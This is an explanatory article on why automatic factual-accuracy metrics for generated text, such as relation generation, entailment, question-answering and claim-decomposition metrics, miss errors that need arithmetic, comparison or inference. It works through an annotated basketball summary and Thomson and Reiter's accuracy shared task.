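# Why automatic factual-error metrics miss errors that need calculation or inference

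## Background: errors that can be looked up and errors that must be worked out

A factual-error metric automatically compares a text with its source data or document, and either scores the text's accuracy or marks its errors. Developers use these metrics on systems that write weather forecasts, medical summaries or sports reports, because careful human checking is slow. Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, put the cost of checking a 300-word basketball summary at about US$30, with three people each spending 20 to 30 minutes on it. Metrics are much cheaper, and the better ones find most wrong names and miscopied numbers, but they find far fewer of the errors that can be detected only by adding, comparing or drawing an inference.

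### One game, four errors

Thomson and Reiter ran a shared task, an open competition in which research teams tried to find the errors in computer-written summaries of basketball games. The automatic entries struggled with the complex errors. To illustrate the kinds of error, Thomson and Reiter combined fragments of several systems' output into a short summary of a real game, making some changes by hand. According to the summary, the Memphis Grizzlies, with a record of five wins and two losses, beat the Phoenix Suns 102-91. In a "strong" first half they "out-scored" Phoenix by 59 points to 42. Marc Gasol had 18 points, "leading the Grizzlies", and then "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points".

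The final score is right, but Thomson and Reiter list ten errors in the rest of the text. Four of them are enough to introduce the terms. A source is the data or document against which a checker compares a text. Here the source is mainly the box score, the table of each player's and each team's statistics. Land of Basketball's *Game Stats* has the full box score for this game, played on 5 November 2014. A claim is one statement in the text that can be true or false, and a sentence usually contains several.

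The text gives Memphis 2 losses, but the team had none. It improved to 5-0, according to the recap *Grizzlies 102, Suns 91*. If the source lists each team's record, a checker can find the error by comparing the 0 losses there with the 2 in the text. The loss count is then a copied fact, meaning one stated directly in the source.

The half-time score, by contrast, must be calculated, because the box score lists points only by quarter. Memphis scored 26 and 20 in the first two quarters, for a total of 46, and Phoenix scored 27 and 25, for a total of 52, so Phoenix led by six. This is a derived fact, meaning one that a checker must work out from the source by arithmetic, comparison, counting or applying a definition.

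The word "leading" is an error that can be found only by comparing Gasol's total with his teammates'. He did score 18 points, but Mike Conley scored 24 and Courtney Lee 22, so Gasol was third on the team.

Isaiah Thomas also scored exactly 15 points, but for the Suns. Because the sentence comes straight after one about Gasol and the Grizzlies, "added" leads a reader to think that Thomas played for Memphis and that his points count toward its total. Thomson and Reiter class this as a context error, also called a pragmatic error, which is a literally true statement that leads the reader to a false conclusion because of where it appears. The other three are semantic errors, meaning the statements themselves are false.

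Whether a fact is copied or derived depends on the source as well as the claim. If a different website printed the half-time score, 46-52 would be a copied fact. A checker without a table of team records would have to derive Memphis's loss count by going through its games one by one.

### What a checker has to do

Detecting the four errors takes quite different kinds of work. The table below lists the operations from simplest to most complex, using claims about the same game. Some claims come from the annotated summary, and others are invented to fit the box score.

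| Operation | Claim | Working |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a value | Gasol scored 18 points | One cell has 18. True |
| Match two forms of one value | Memphis made half its shots | The table has 40-80 and .500. True |
| Add or average | Memphis led 59-42 at half-time | 26 + 20 = 46; 27 + 25 = 52. False |
| Compare or rank | Gasol was Memphis's top scorer | Of ten players' totals, Conley's 24 and Lee's 22 are higher. False |
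| Apply a definition | Conley had a double-double | 24 points and 11 assists, with 1 rebound, 2 steals and no blocks. True |
| Establish that nothing else qualifies | After mentions of Conley and Gasol only: "The only other Grizzly in double figures was Randolph" | Randolph had 10 points, but Lee had 22. False |
| Recover what a reader will infer | After a sentence about Gasol: "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points" | The number is right and the implied team is wrong. Misleading |

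Even the second step requires deciding how close two answers must be to match. *FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on company reports and needed to count "$1,230 million" and "USD 1.23 billion" as the same answer. Its rule converts both to plain numbers and rounds them to the coarser of the two precisions. This is sensible, but it means that "$1 billion" would match a true figure of $1.4 billion.

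Sometimes the data lacks the numbers needed for even a simple calculation. The annotated summary also says that Thomas has averaged 19 points for the season so far, which can't be checked from one game's box score. Thomson and Reiter put this claim in a separate category, "not checkable", because their annotators would have had to go through every earlier game.

To check a ranking, a checker must establish which players are being compared and on what statistic. Conley's 24 points were the most by anyone in the game, one more than Eric Bledsoe scored for Phoenix. Human writers also get the comparison group wrong. *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text* (Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan, 2023) describes a published summary that gave Kemba Walker a "game-high" 28 points, although Paul George scored 36 for the other team. Walker had the most points only on his own team. The statistic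 matters too, because Gasol led the Grizzlies in steals, with four, but Conley led them in points.

A double-double has an exact definition: ten or more in exactly two of points, rebounds, assists, steals and blocks. A checker has to know the definition and test five numbers against it. Thresholds also make small errors matter more. Thomson and colleagues point out that changing 9 rebounds to 10 may be worse than changing them to 8, because the first mistake can create a double-double that never happened. Other words, such as "led", have no exact definition. Thomson and Reiter compare a player who has 25 points and nothing else with one who has 22 points, 10 assists and 10 rebounds. The first scored more, but one could argue that the second "led". Their annotators disagreed about the word a few times.

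Checking "only other" combines several of these tasks. For a sentence about a Brooklyn Nets player, Thomson and Reiter say a checker must establish that the player had double figures and belonged to the team, which other Nets had double figures, and that the text had already mentioned all of them. The last condition depends on the text rather than the box score. In the table's example, one earlier mention of Lee would make the sentence about Randolph true. A checker that reads one sentence at a time therefore cannot tell whether the sentence is true. It also cannot detect the error about Thomas's 15 points, which appears only when two sentences are read together.

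Researchers who work with tables have drawn up similar lists. *TabFact* (2019), a collection of statements to check against tables, has an appendix of "higher-order operations" that includes aggregation, superlatives, comparatives and ordinals. *Logical Natural Language Generation from Open-Domain Tables* (2020) adds "only", for the one entry that has a given property. *FreshTab* (Onderková, Plátek and colleagues, 2025) uses nine operations, including "simple", counting and negation. All of these lists classify statements by their logic, and none includes a category for what the reader infers, although *FreshTab* did give its human annotators a separate "misleading" category for errors.

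Results from Zhang and colleagues give some support for reading the ladder as a scale of difficulty. They hid numbers in annual reports and asked language models to restore them from the accompanying tables. Human experts judged 300 of the numbers answerable. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 correctly restored 93.9% of the 212 that needed only a lookup, 87.9% of the 58 that needed a comparison of one quantity across periods or categories, 72.7% of the 22 that needed a calculation with two quantities, and 37.5% of the 8 that needed something longer, though that last figure is only three correct answers. On a larger set, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better on the two middle groups than on lookups, but that set was grouped using models that had already answered correctly. So weaker models do lose accuracy as the calculation grows, but accuracy doesn't necessarily fall at every step. The counts may matter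 more, because when seven facts in ten need only a lookup, a checker can do very badly on the rest and still have a respectable overall score.

### True in the world, or derivable from the source

So far, "wrong" has meant untrue of the game. Information can also be judged by whether it can be derived from the system's input, and the two standards sometimes disagree. Thomson and colleagues call the first real-world accuracy and the second fidelity to data.

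In *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, Thomson and Reiter (2020) present their annotation method using a longer version of the Grizzlies summary, which includes the claim that the Suns play next in Boston. The system had no data about the next game, so this was a guess, and it was wrong. A correct guess would have been accurate in the world but still unfaithful to the data. In their other example, the data mark a game as a home game for Memphis without naming the city. The phrase "in Memphis" is then very probably true, but not certain, since the league plays some games abroad. It is always an error under fidelity to data, but under real-world accuracy it is an error only in the rare cases when the game took place elsewhere.

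Thomson and Reiter chose to judge statements against the real world rather than the input, arguing that this fits what users want and that good summaries should include likely inferences. This standard is also easier for annotators who know the sport, because they don't have to check whether the input contains something they know to be true. For a summary of a document, the intended standard is often the input.

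Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the difference down formally, for answers that a checker compares with a reference $R$. ("Hallucination" is the usual word for a language model's unsupported or false statements.) Writing $R \models c$ for "the reference supports claim $c$", an answer fails the faithfulness standard if

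$$\exists c:\ R \not\models c$$

and fails the factual standard if

$$\exists c:\ R \models \neg c \ \text{ or } \ (c \text{ is a specific factual claim and } c \text{ is false}).$$

Under the first standard, an answer fails if any of its claims lacks support. Under the second, it fails only if someone shows that a claim conflicts with the reference or is untrue. A correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference therefore fails the first standard but passes the second.

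A correct derived fact should pass both. A half-time score of 46-52 is true and follows from the quarter scores, but it has no counterpart in the source, so a checker that looks for one will find nothing. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) calls a sentence explicitly supported if it follows from the document and every event, relation or state in it has an equivalent there. A sentence is implicitly supported if it follows but something in it has no equivalent. The paper's example of implicit support is the statement that the 2021 athletics championships were not the first awarded without a bidding process, which a reader can work out from an article that mentions the 2007 case. Of the paper's 2,044 sentences from machine-written summaries, 61% had explicit support and 13% had implicit support.

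Ding and colleagues call another 9% out-dependent, meaning true given the document plus some outside knowledge. One summary states that Jack Nicklaus won the Masters six times where the article describes him collecting green jackets, so a reader has to know that the Masters champion receives a green jacket. Another dates the 46th Booker Prize to 2014, which is in effect a calculation with one number missing from the source. The double-double is hard to classify because Ding and colleagues treat word meanings as part of reading any document and facts about the world as outside knowledge, and its definition could be seen as either a word meaning or a fact about basketball. Two careful annotators could disagree, and the same correct claim would then be listed as supported by one and doubtful by the other.

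### Recall, precision and two ways to fail

To test a metric, researchers compare the errors it flags with a gold mistake list, which contains the errors that several human annotators agree on. Recall is the share of the listed errors that the metric finds, and precision is the share of its flags that are real errors.

The Grizzlies summary has ten listed errors: the loss count, the day, the arena, "strong", "out-scored", 59, 42, "leading", the phrase about Thomas, and his season average. A metric that only looks things up might flag the loss count, the day and the arena, and mistakenly flag Gasol's 18 points, which are correct. Three of its four flags would be right, so its precision would be 75%. It would find three of the ten errors, so its recall would be 30%. The seven errors it missed all need more than a lookup.

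A metric can fail on derived facts by passing a wrong one or by flagging a correct one. Neither 59 nor 42, the numbers in the incorrect half-time score, is in the box score, so a metric that flags every number it cannot find would correctly flag both as errors. But it would also flag the correct score, a 52-46 Suns lead, because those numbers are not in the box score either. A more lenient metric, which passes any number without a counterpart in the box score, would accept both versions. Neither metric distinguishes the true score from the false one, so the two errors the first metric catches are not evidence that it can do the addition.

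Wrongly flagging correct answers can be a larger problem for checkers than missing errors. Valjakka and colleagues collected 900 answers to general-knowledge questions, and a human annotator judged 499 of them correct by the factual standard. They then ran automatic checkers on the same answers. A strict entailment model, which is trained to decide whether one text follows from another, flagged 468 of the 499 correct answers and missed only 6 of the other 401. GPT-5.4, prompted with the faithfulness standard, flagged 381 correct answers and missed 4 bad ones. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 84 and missed 43 with the same prompt, so capable models may apply the same instruction quite differently. When the prompt told GPT-5.4 to separate what the reference lacks from what it contradicts, its false alarms fell to 76 and its misses rose to 47. The references were very short, and many of the false alarms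 were about true extra details rather than calculations. The results therefore show how strongly the choice of standard can affect a checker, but they don't measure how often a checker would reject a correct half-time score.

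## Analysis of design: what each kind of metric computes

Whether a metric can catch a wrong half-time score depends partly on how it works, which is easiest to see by following the score through each computation. Most metrics belong to one of five families: word overlap, relation extraction, entailment, question answering and claim decomposition. A language model prompted to judge a whole text has no comparable fixed steps to trace.

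The examples use the small table below as their source. Its quarter scores are invented, but they add up to the real half-time totals of 46 and 52 and to the real final score. No number occurs twice, so every matched number can be traced to a single cell.

| Team | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grizzlies | 25 | 21 | 30 | 26 | 102 |
| Suns | 29 | 23 | 20 | 19 | 91 |

The wrong sentence is "The Grizzlies outscored the Suns 59 to 42 in the first half", and the right one is "The Suns outscored the Grizzlies 52 to 46 in the first half". A metric passes the test only if it flags the first and accepts the second.

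The other test sentence is again "The only other Grizzly in double figures was Randolph", which is false if the preceding text mentions only Conley and Gasol, but true if it also mentions Lee.

### Word overlap with a reference text

BLEU and ROUGE do not use the source at all. They compare the text with a reference, which is a human-written text about the same data or document, by counting shared n-grams (runs of $n$ consecutive words). The basic quantity is

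$$p_n = \frac{\text{number of the text's } n\text{-grams that also occur in the reference}}{\text{number of } n\text{-grams in the text}}$$

BLEU combines $p_1$ to $p_4$, the shares of the text's one- to four-word sequences that appear in the reference, with a penalty for texts that are too short. ROUGE also measures how much of the reference the text covers.

Suppose the reference contains the right sentence word for word. The wrong sentence reverses the teams and has both numbers wrong, yet 10 of its 12 words and 6 of its 11 word pairs occur in the reference. "Phoenix led by six points at the break" is true, but only one of its eight words, "the", occurs there. The false sentence therefore scores far higher than the true one. The general reason, according to *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020), is that these metrics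 weight all n-grams equally, so high overlap elsewhere can outweigh a small change that reverses the meaning. Adding "only" to a sentence is one such change.

The reference may also not mention half-time, in which case the metric has nothing to compare the score with. Thomson and colleagues point out that a game's story can be told correctly in many ways, with no exact set of facts to include.

PARENT, a variant for texts written from data, also counts n-grams from the source (Rebuffel, Scialom and colleagues, 2021, *Data-QuestEval*). This gives credit for a true copied fact that the reference omits, but the table contains none of the numbers 46, 52, 59 and 42. BERTScore matches words by their vectors, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents them in context, so it can recognise synonyms. It still needs a reference, and whether it treats 59 as close to 52 depends on the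 language model rather than the formula. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues, 2024) found that, despite their faults, BLEU and ROUGE were still the most used metrics in the 2023 conference papers on text generation that it surveyed.

### Extracting triples and looking them up

The relation generation metric does use the source. Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017), in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, designed it for computer-written basketball summaries. Their data has 628 records per game on average, each with an entity $e$, a value $m$ and a type $t$, such as (Russell Westbrook, 50, points). The metric has four steps:

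1. Within each sentence, pair every player, team or city with every number or other possible value.
2. Use a trained classifier to predict the type of each pair, with "none" as one of the options.
3. Discard the "none" pairs and look up the remaining triples in the records.
4. Report the share of triples that the records contain.

If $R$ is the set of distinct triples extracted from the text and $s$ is the set of records, the score is

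$$\text{RG precision} = \frac{|R \cap s|}{|R|}$$

The records give points by quarter and for the whole game, but have no type for points in a half. The metric extracts pairs such as (Grizzlies, 59) and (Suns, 42) from the wrong sentence. If the classifier labels these pairs "none", the metric ignores them and the error doesn't affect the score. If it assigns them an existing type, such as points in the whole game, the lookup fails and the metric reports an error, but the pairs from the right sentence would fail the same lookup.

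The training pushes the classifier towards "none". Wiseman and colleagues did not label pairs by hand. They checked whether each pair in a human-written summary matched a record, and trained the classifier to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{e,m} \log \sum_{t' \in t(e,m)} p(t' \mid e, m; \theta)$$

$t(e,m)$ is the set of types under which the records list that entity with that value. It can have several members, because a player may have five rebounds and five assists, and it contains only "none" if no record matches. Suppose a human writer correctly gives the Suns 52 points in the first half. If no record pairs the Suns with 52, the label is "none", and training makes the classifier more confident that the team and the number are unrelated. Correct derived facts in the training texts therefore train the classifier to ignore derived facts. If the records list 52 for the Suns under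 some other type, the label is that type, which is also wrong. Thomson and colleagues note that the training data also never labels an invented fact as invented.

Thomson and Reiter found that the metric missed a false statement that the Raptors had outscored the Heat 64-52 in the first half, for which the data had only quarter scores. It also could not detect that a player's "37 points in the last two games" should have been 33, because it had no data for the earlier game.

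The sentence about Randolph contains no number, so the metric will probably extract nothing from it. If the writer adds "with 10 points", the metric extracts (Randolph, 10, points), finds the record and raises the text's score, even though the sentence is still false. Isaiah Thomas's 15 points would count as correct in the same way, since the triple doesn't include the team that a reader infers. Even copied facts can be missed when the name is in one sentence and the number in the next. *Text-to-Table* (2021) compared two extraction methods on this kind of data. The one that looked beyond the sentence did better, which the paper attributes to facts that need context from other sentences.

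Developers can extend the list of records. Thomson and Reiter's version of the metric also covered the day of the week and each team's next opponents, and a first-half total would be easy to add. But each addition covers only one kind of derived fact, which someone has to think of beforehand. The classifier also misses relations that the records do support. In Wiseman and colleagues' own test, it recovered only about 60% of them, and Thomson and Reiter found that the whole metric caught little more than a third of the name and number errors. One advantage of the metric is that a developer can trace every flag to a particular triple.

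### Entailment: the best sentence decides

An entailment model takes a premise and a hypothesis and gives probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral. Its training examples are mostly pairs of single sentences. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, therefore split both the document and the summary into sentences and ran the model on every pair. Their example has a document of four sentences and a summary of three, with these entailment probabilities:

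| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The simple version of their metric keeps the highest value in each column and averages the results. If $E_{ij}$ is the value in row $i$ and column $j$, and the summary has $N$ sentences, then

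$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \max_i E_{ij}$$

The three maxima are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, and the score is 0.67. The third summary sentence lowers the score because no document sentence supports it.

To apply this to the half-time claim, we can write the table as sentences, such as "The Grizzlies scored 25 points in the first quarter". The correct version of the claim follows from four of these sentences together but from none of them alone. Even an entailment model that never makes a mistake will therefore give every pair in the column a low entailment probability, so the maximum will be low too. The same happens with the wrong version. A better entailment model can't help, because no pair contains enough information to tell the correct version from the wrong one.

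Laban and colleagues had a good reason to split the document. Given a whole document and an inconsistent summary, an entailment model put the probability of entailment at 0.91. They tested different splits on six sets of news summaries, using balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on consistent and on inconsistent summaries, where guessing gives 50%). With a model trained on one standard entailment dataset, the simple version scored 57.4% when it compared each summary sentence with the whole document and 70.3% when it compared single sentences. Splitting therefore improved the overall result, but it also made sums across sentences impossible to check. With a model also trained on a second dataset, the scores were 73.1% for the whole document and 72.1% for single sentences, which suggests that better entailment models weaken the case for splitting. Laban and colleagues also mention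 that splitting is risky for summary sentences that combine several document sentences.

The trained version sorts every value in the column into 50 bins and learns how much weight to give each bin. This makes it less dependent on one extreme value. But the bins record only how many sentences scored high or low, not what the sentences say, so it can't use them to check whether two quarter scores add up to 52 or to 42.

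Taking the maximum causes a further problem with "only other". A real entailment model may well give the Randolph sentence a high probability when the premise is "Randolph scored 10 points for the Grizzlies", though the premise doesn't strictly entail it. The sentence about Lee's 22 points refutes the claim, but it can't reduce the score however low its entailment probability is, because the simple version keeps only the highest probability.

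### Entailment with all the facts at once

*Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* (Dušek and Kasner, 2020) avoids this problem by keeping the evidence together. It turns each fact in the data into a sentence with a simple template, such as "Blue Spice is a pub", and checks entailment in both directions. To find omissions, it takes the generated text as the premise and tests each fact as a hypothesis. To find invented content, it joins all the facts into one premise and tests the whole text as the hypothesis. A check passes if entailment is more probable than either neutral or contradiction, and the metric's confidence is the lowest entailment probability across all checks.

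This design puts all four quarter scores in the premise when the model tests the half-time claim, so a model that could add would get both sentences right. The design doesn't guarantee that the trained model will add them, and Dušek and Kasner's error analysis gives some reason to doubt it. Their model wrongly rejected "cheap" for a price range of less than £20 and "adult-only" for a restaurant marked as not family-friendly, though both require only a small step of interpretation and no arithmetic.

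Dušek and Kasner's datasets have short texts and few facts, and on restaurant descriptions their metric agreed with a handcrafted checking script more than 90% of the time. A basketball game is much harder to check this way because its six hundred records, written as sentences, run to thousands of words, while the model they used, RoBERTa, can process only about 512 word pieces at once. The omission check would also penalise every summary for leaving out most of the records. They say that when a system selects its content, a developer can drop this check or apply it only to the selected facts.

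"Only other" also raises a logical difficulty. If the premise lists Lee's 22 points for the Grizzlies, a perfect model can reject the false version. The true version requires that no other Grizzly reached ten, which the premise's sentences do not establish unless the list is known to be complete. A reader of a box score assumes that it lists everyone who played. An entailment model that relies only on what the premise states may label the true sentence neutral, and the metric will then flag it.

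### Training errors made by swapping words

FactCC reads the whole document but checks one summary sentence at a time. It is a classifier, and its training examples explain a good deal about what it can be expected to learn. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, had no large set of labelled errors, so they generated just over a million examples from news articles. They took a sentence from an article and either left its meaning alone or changed it by rule:

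| Change | What it does | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Translates the sentence into another language and back | Correct |
| Entity swap | Replaces a name with another name from the article | Incorrect |
| Number swap | Replaces a number or date with another from the article | Incorrect |
| Pronoun swap | Replaces, for example, "his" with "your" | Incorrect |
| Negation | Adds or removes "not" | Incorrect |

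They also duplicated or deleted random words in examples of both kinds, so that the classifier would tolerate clumsy output. In one number swap, a \$12.6 million lien on a house becomes \$3.45 million. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021) calls this kind of training data "entity-centric".

Every number in these examples comes from the article, in both correct and incorrect claims, except where translation happened to change one. None of the correct claims requires a sum, since each began as a sentence in the article. The set contains nothing like a half-time score. Training would teach FactCC to reject "The Grizzlies scored 21 points in the first quarter", which uses the second-quarter number, but not how to judge a claim containing 46 or 59, neither of which is in the source.

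The choice made sense for the summarisers of the time. Kryściński and colleagues found that those systems mostly paraphrased single sentences and that their errors were usually wrong names, numbers and pronouns. On 503 real summary sentences, FactCC reached a balanced accuracy of 74%, against 52% for a similar classifier trained on ordinary entailment data. They found that most of the cases it got wrong were common-sense mistakes, which are hard to produce by rule. They also acknowledge that checking one summary sentence at a time leaves out errors that depend on another sentence in the summary, which would include "only other". The trained version of SummaC later learned its weights from 10,000 of the synthetic examples.

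### Asking questions of the source

Question-answering metrics turn each part of the text into a question and put it to the source. Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, describe the common procedure. The metric selects possible answers $a_i$ from the summary $S$, usually names and noun phrases, and generates a question $q_i$ for each. It discards questions that do not lead back to the original answer when put to the summary. It then answers the rest from the source document $D$ and averages the similarity of the answers:

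$$y_S = \frac{1}{|\text{span}(S)|} \sum_{a_i \in \text{span}(S)} \text{sim}\big(A(q_i, D),\, a_i\big)$$

A question generated from the wrong sentence might be "How many points did the Grizzlies score in the first half?", with 59 as the expected answer. In QAGS, the version by Wang and colleagues, the answering model can only copy a passage from the source, because they assume that facts appear as stretches of text in both documents. The correct answer, 46, does not appear in the source. A perfect model of this type would mark the question as unanswerable, so the similarity would be zero for both the wrong sentence and the right one, where the expected answer is 46.

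A model that writes its answers removes this obstacle. Rebuffel and colleagues built a metric for tables that uses such a model. They flattened each table into text and trained the model on questions generated from human-written descriptions of similar tables. The model can produce any number, including 46, but its training includes addition only if those descriptions contain sums. They also replaced word matching with BERTScore, so that "France" in a table can match "French" in a sentence. This tolerance can be a drawback for numbers, because 46 and 59 should get no credit for being similar. On a set of short descriptions, their metric's scores correlated at 0.74 with human ratings of meaning, compared with 0.64 for PARENT.

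Questions can also copy the error they are meant to detect. "Which team outscored the Suns 59 to 42 in the first half?" has no true answer, so the metric may mark the team name as wrong and never check the numbers. Kamoi and colleagues measured this on news summaries in which human annotators had marked the wrong words. In one group of very short summaries, 93% of the questions that a leading metric generated from faulty summaries repeated information that was not in the article. The question-answering metrics were worse at finding the wrong words on all three test sets than a crude baseline that checked whether each word appeared in the article. Human-written questions did not solve the problem either, and Kamoi and colleagues conclude that stronger models alone can't fix it. About 26% of the wrong words were outside any name or noun phrase, so these metrics did not check them.

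For the other test sentence, the natural question is "Who was the only other Grizzly in double figures?" Four Grizzlies were in double figures, and the question doesn't specify which of them the text has already mentioned. If the model answers "Randolph", the false sentence passes. If it answers "Lee" or finds no answer, the metric flags the sentence. Either way, the true version would produce the same question and result.

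### Splitting a text into claims

FActScore, by Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, was designed for longer texts, originally biographies checked against Wikipedia. A language model breaks the text into atomic facts, which are short sentences with one piece of information each. For each fact, the metric retrieves passages from the knowledge source, and a language model decides whether they support it. If a text yields $n$ atomic facts and the source supports $k$ of them, then

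$$\text{score} = \frac{k}{n}$$

The definition assumes that there is no debate about whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that pieces of information in the source don't conflict or overlap. *OpenFActScore* (2025) uses the same two steps and assumptions.

Splitting the wrong half-time sentence gives claims like "The Grizzlies scored 59 points in the first half", "The Suns scored 42 points in the first half" and "The Grizzlies outscored the Suns in the first half". Each is already atomic, but checking the scores still requires adding separate numbers from the source, and splitting the claims further would not make that easier.

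The retriever has to find the evidence needed to check the claim. A typical retriever ranks passages by how closely they resemble the claim, so in a large collection it may rank a report of the first half of another Grizzlies game above a line about the first quarter of this one. If it returns both quarter scores, the language model can add 25 and 21 and reject the claimed 59, but the retriever isn't designed to select numbers that need to be combined.

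Min and colleagues' error analysis suggests that evidence is often spread out. They examined 30 of a search-based system's statements that annotators had marked as unsupported. In 13 cases a single Wikipedia sentence contradicted the statement, but in 7 the annotator had to read the whole page, often to establish that something was missing. One of the 7 was a claim that Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, which neither her page nor the film's page mentions. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) criticises FActScore for failing when the relevant information is on a different page.

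Splitting also removes the links between claims. The instructions in *FactReasoner* (2025) require each atomic statement to make sense alone, use names instead of pronouns and add nothing the text doesn't explicitly state. In the Isaiah Thomas example, this produces the true statement "Isaiah Thomas scored 15 points" but drops the suggestion that he played for Memphis before any checking begins.

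"Only other" could come out of the splitting in at least three ways, with different verdicts even if the checker makes no mistakes:

| Claim after splitting | Text mentions Conley and Gasol (original false) | Text also mentions Lee (original true) |
|---|---|---|
| Randolph was in double figures | Accepted, wrongly | Accepted |
| Randolph was the only Grizzly in double figures | Rejected, for the wrong reason | Rejected, wrongly |
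| Apart from the players already named in the text, listed in full, Randolph was the only Grizzly in double figures | Rejected | Accepted |

Only the last version preserves the meaning, and to write it the model has to go back through the text and list everyone mentioned.

Recent successors try to keep more of this information. *TriQua* (2026) instructs the model to use the question and the surrounding context when it splits a text, and to attach qualifiers to each relation. *ElementCheck* (2026) includes a prompt for rating a sentence's complexity, with high ratings for claims that can be verified only by chaining two or more facts. A claim about a half-time score fits that description. But the rating is meant to show whether a sentence would benefit from splitting, and splitting doesn't do the addition needed to check the score. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking,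 found no criterion in the work it covers that guarantees that breaking a claim into atoms preserves its truth. It adds that even a split that preserves truth may lose what the original implied.

### Which failures would survive a perfect model

We can separate design limits from training weaknesses by imagining that every trained part works perfectly and asking what would still go wrong. The table applies this test to the six causes of the failures above.

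| Cause | Where it applies | Would perfect trained parts remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The source has nothing that matches the needed fact | Relation generation; question answering that copies its answers | No. The record or passage does not exist |
| The metric chooses evidence by its similarity to the claim | Claim decomposition with retrieval | Only if the retriever learns to fetch all the parts of a calculation |
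| The best single sentence decides | SummaC, simple version | No. The answer needs several sentences at once |
| The metric checks claims separately | Relation generation, SummaC, FactCC, question answering, claim decomposition | Only where an earlier step writes the missing context into the claim |
| Training errors are mostly swapped names and numbers | FactCC; SummaC's trained version, through its weights | For FactCC, yes. It reads the whole document, so a classifier could learn to add |
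| One score covers every type of error | All families | No, but developers can report separate results |

This distinction affects what to repair. A better entailment model would not solve the half-time problem in SummaC, but it might in Dušek and Kasner's metric. FactCC could need different training examples, or possibly just a stronger base model, since a model that has learned arithmetic elsewhere may apply it to a half-time score without being trained on one. Analyzing the design can't settle which remedy FactCC needs, or show how often derived facts occur in real texts and how often a given metric gets them wrong. Those questions require measurements. For example, *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) reports that every metric tested did worse on summaries where surface features were a poor guide.

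A single score can mislead developers even when a metric's other faults are small. Suppose two summaries make 20 claims each, and one has two miscopied numbers while the other has two wrong half-time scores. Both are 90% accurate, but a metric that catches errors in copied numbers and misses errors in derived ones gives the first 90% and the second 100%. A developer who picks the system with the higher score will pick the one whose errors the metric misses. If the developer then trains systems to raise that score, miscopied numbers will become rarer, but wrong half-time scores will go unpenalized.

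## Annotated system outputs: the basketball accuracy task

Basketball summaries show that inaccurate texts can score highly in practice. Many papers used relation generation to measure the accuracy of their systems, and Thomson and colleagues note that two systems published in 2019 and 2020 achieved precision above 0.87 on this metric. When human annotators checked 30 summaries from each system, they found an average of 18.8 errors per summary for the older one and 16.8 for the newer. Precision can be high despite these errors because the metric scores only the facts it extracts.

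Thomson and Reiter estimate that a publishable sports story would need to average less than one error, and preferably 0.1. The systems were far from that, but the totals alone did not show which errors the metrics missed. To find out, they needed texts in which people had already marked the errors. They developed an annotation protocol in 2020, and in 2021 they used the resulting list of errors to test the metrics that other research teams entered in their shared task.

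### How the annotators made the list

Thomson and Reiter tried the protocol on 21 summaries, using annotators recruited on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks. To qualify, applicants had to find at least 70% of the known errors in a text that had already been annotated. Of the 18 applicants, ten made no effort, four found too few errors, and one passed but took no further work. The remaining three all played or watched basketball regularly. They earned US$8 per summary, or about US$20 an hour. With Amazon's 20% fee, having all three check a summary cost just under US$30.

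For the shared task, three annotators checked 90 summaries, 30 from each of three neural systems. Thomson and Reiter gave the competing teams 60 of these, with the annotations, as training data and kept 30 as a test set. The annotators marked the exact words that were wrong and gave each mark one of six types:

| Type | What it covers | Errors in 60 training texts | Errors in 30 test texts |
|---|---|---|---|
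| Number | A wrong number, in digits or words | 474 | 224 |
| Name | A wrong person, team, place or day of the week | 317 | 212 |
| Word | Any other wrong word, such as "out-scored" | 334 | 140 |
| Context | A true statement that misleads where it stands | 51 | 8 |
| Not checkable | A claim for which the data is missing or too slow to search | 37 | 38 |
| Other | Anything else, such as nonsense | 1 | 0 |
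| Total | | 1,214 | 622 |

Thomson and Reiter give the training counts and the test total of 622, but not the test count for each error type. The test counts in the table are derived from their recall figures. If there are 212 name errors, for example, every entry's recall for names corresponds to a whole number of errors. The counts derived this way add up to 622.

The two sets average almost the same number of errors per text, 20.2 and 20.7, but the training texts average about three times as many context errors. Thomson and Reiter (2022) compared three stages of the annotation in *The Accuracy Evaluation Shared Task as a Retrospective Reproduction Study* and similarly found that the average number of errors per text was steady, while the averages for individual systems and error types varied more.

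Annotators could also describe the same mistake in different ways. One generated sentence named a nonexistent player, "Dwyane Dragic", as the only other Raptor in double figures and gave him 22 points off the bench. Two annotators took him to be Goran Dragic, who played for the other team, and marked seven errors in the sentence. The third took him to be Lou Williams, who did play for the Raptors, and had to correct seven numbers, for a total of nine errors. The instructions were to make as few corrections as possible, so the version with seven errors was right. The number of errors recorded therefore depends partly on how annotators interpret a sentence.

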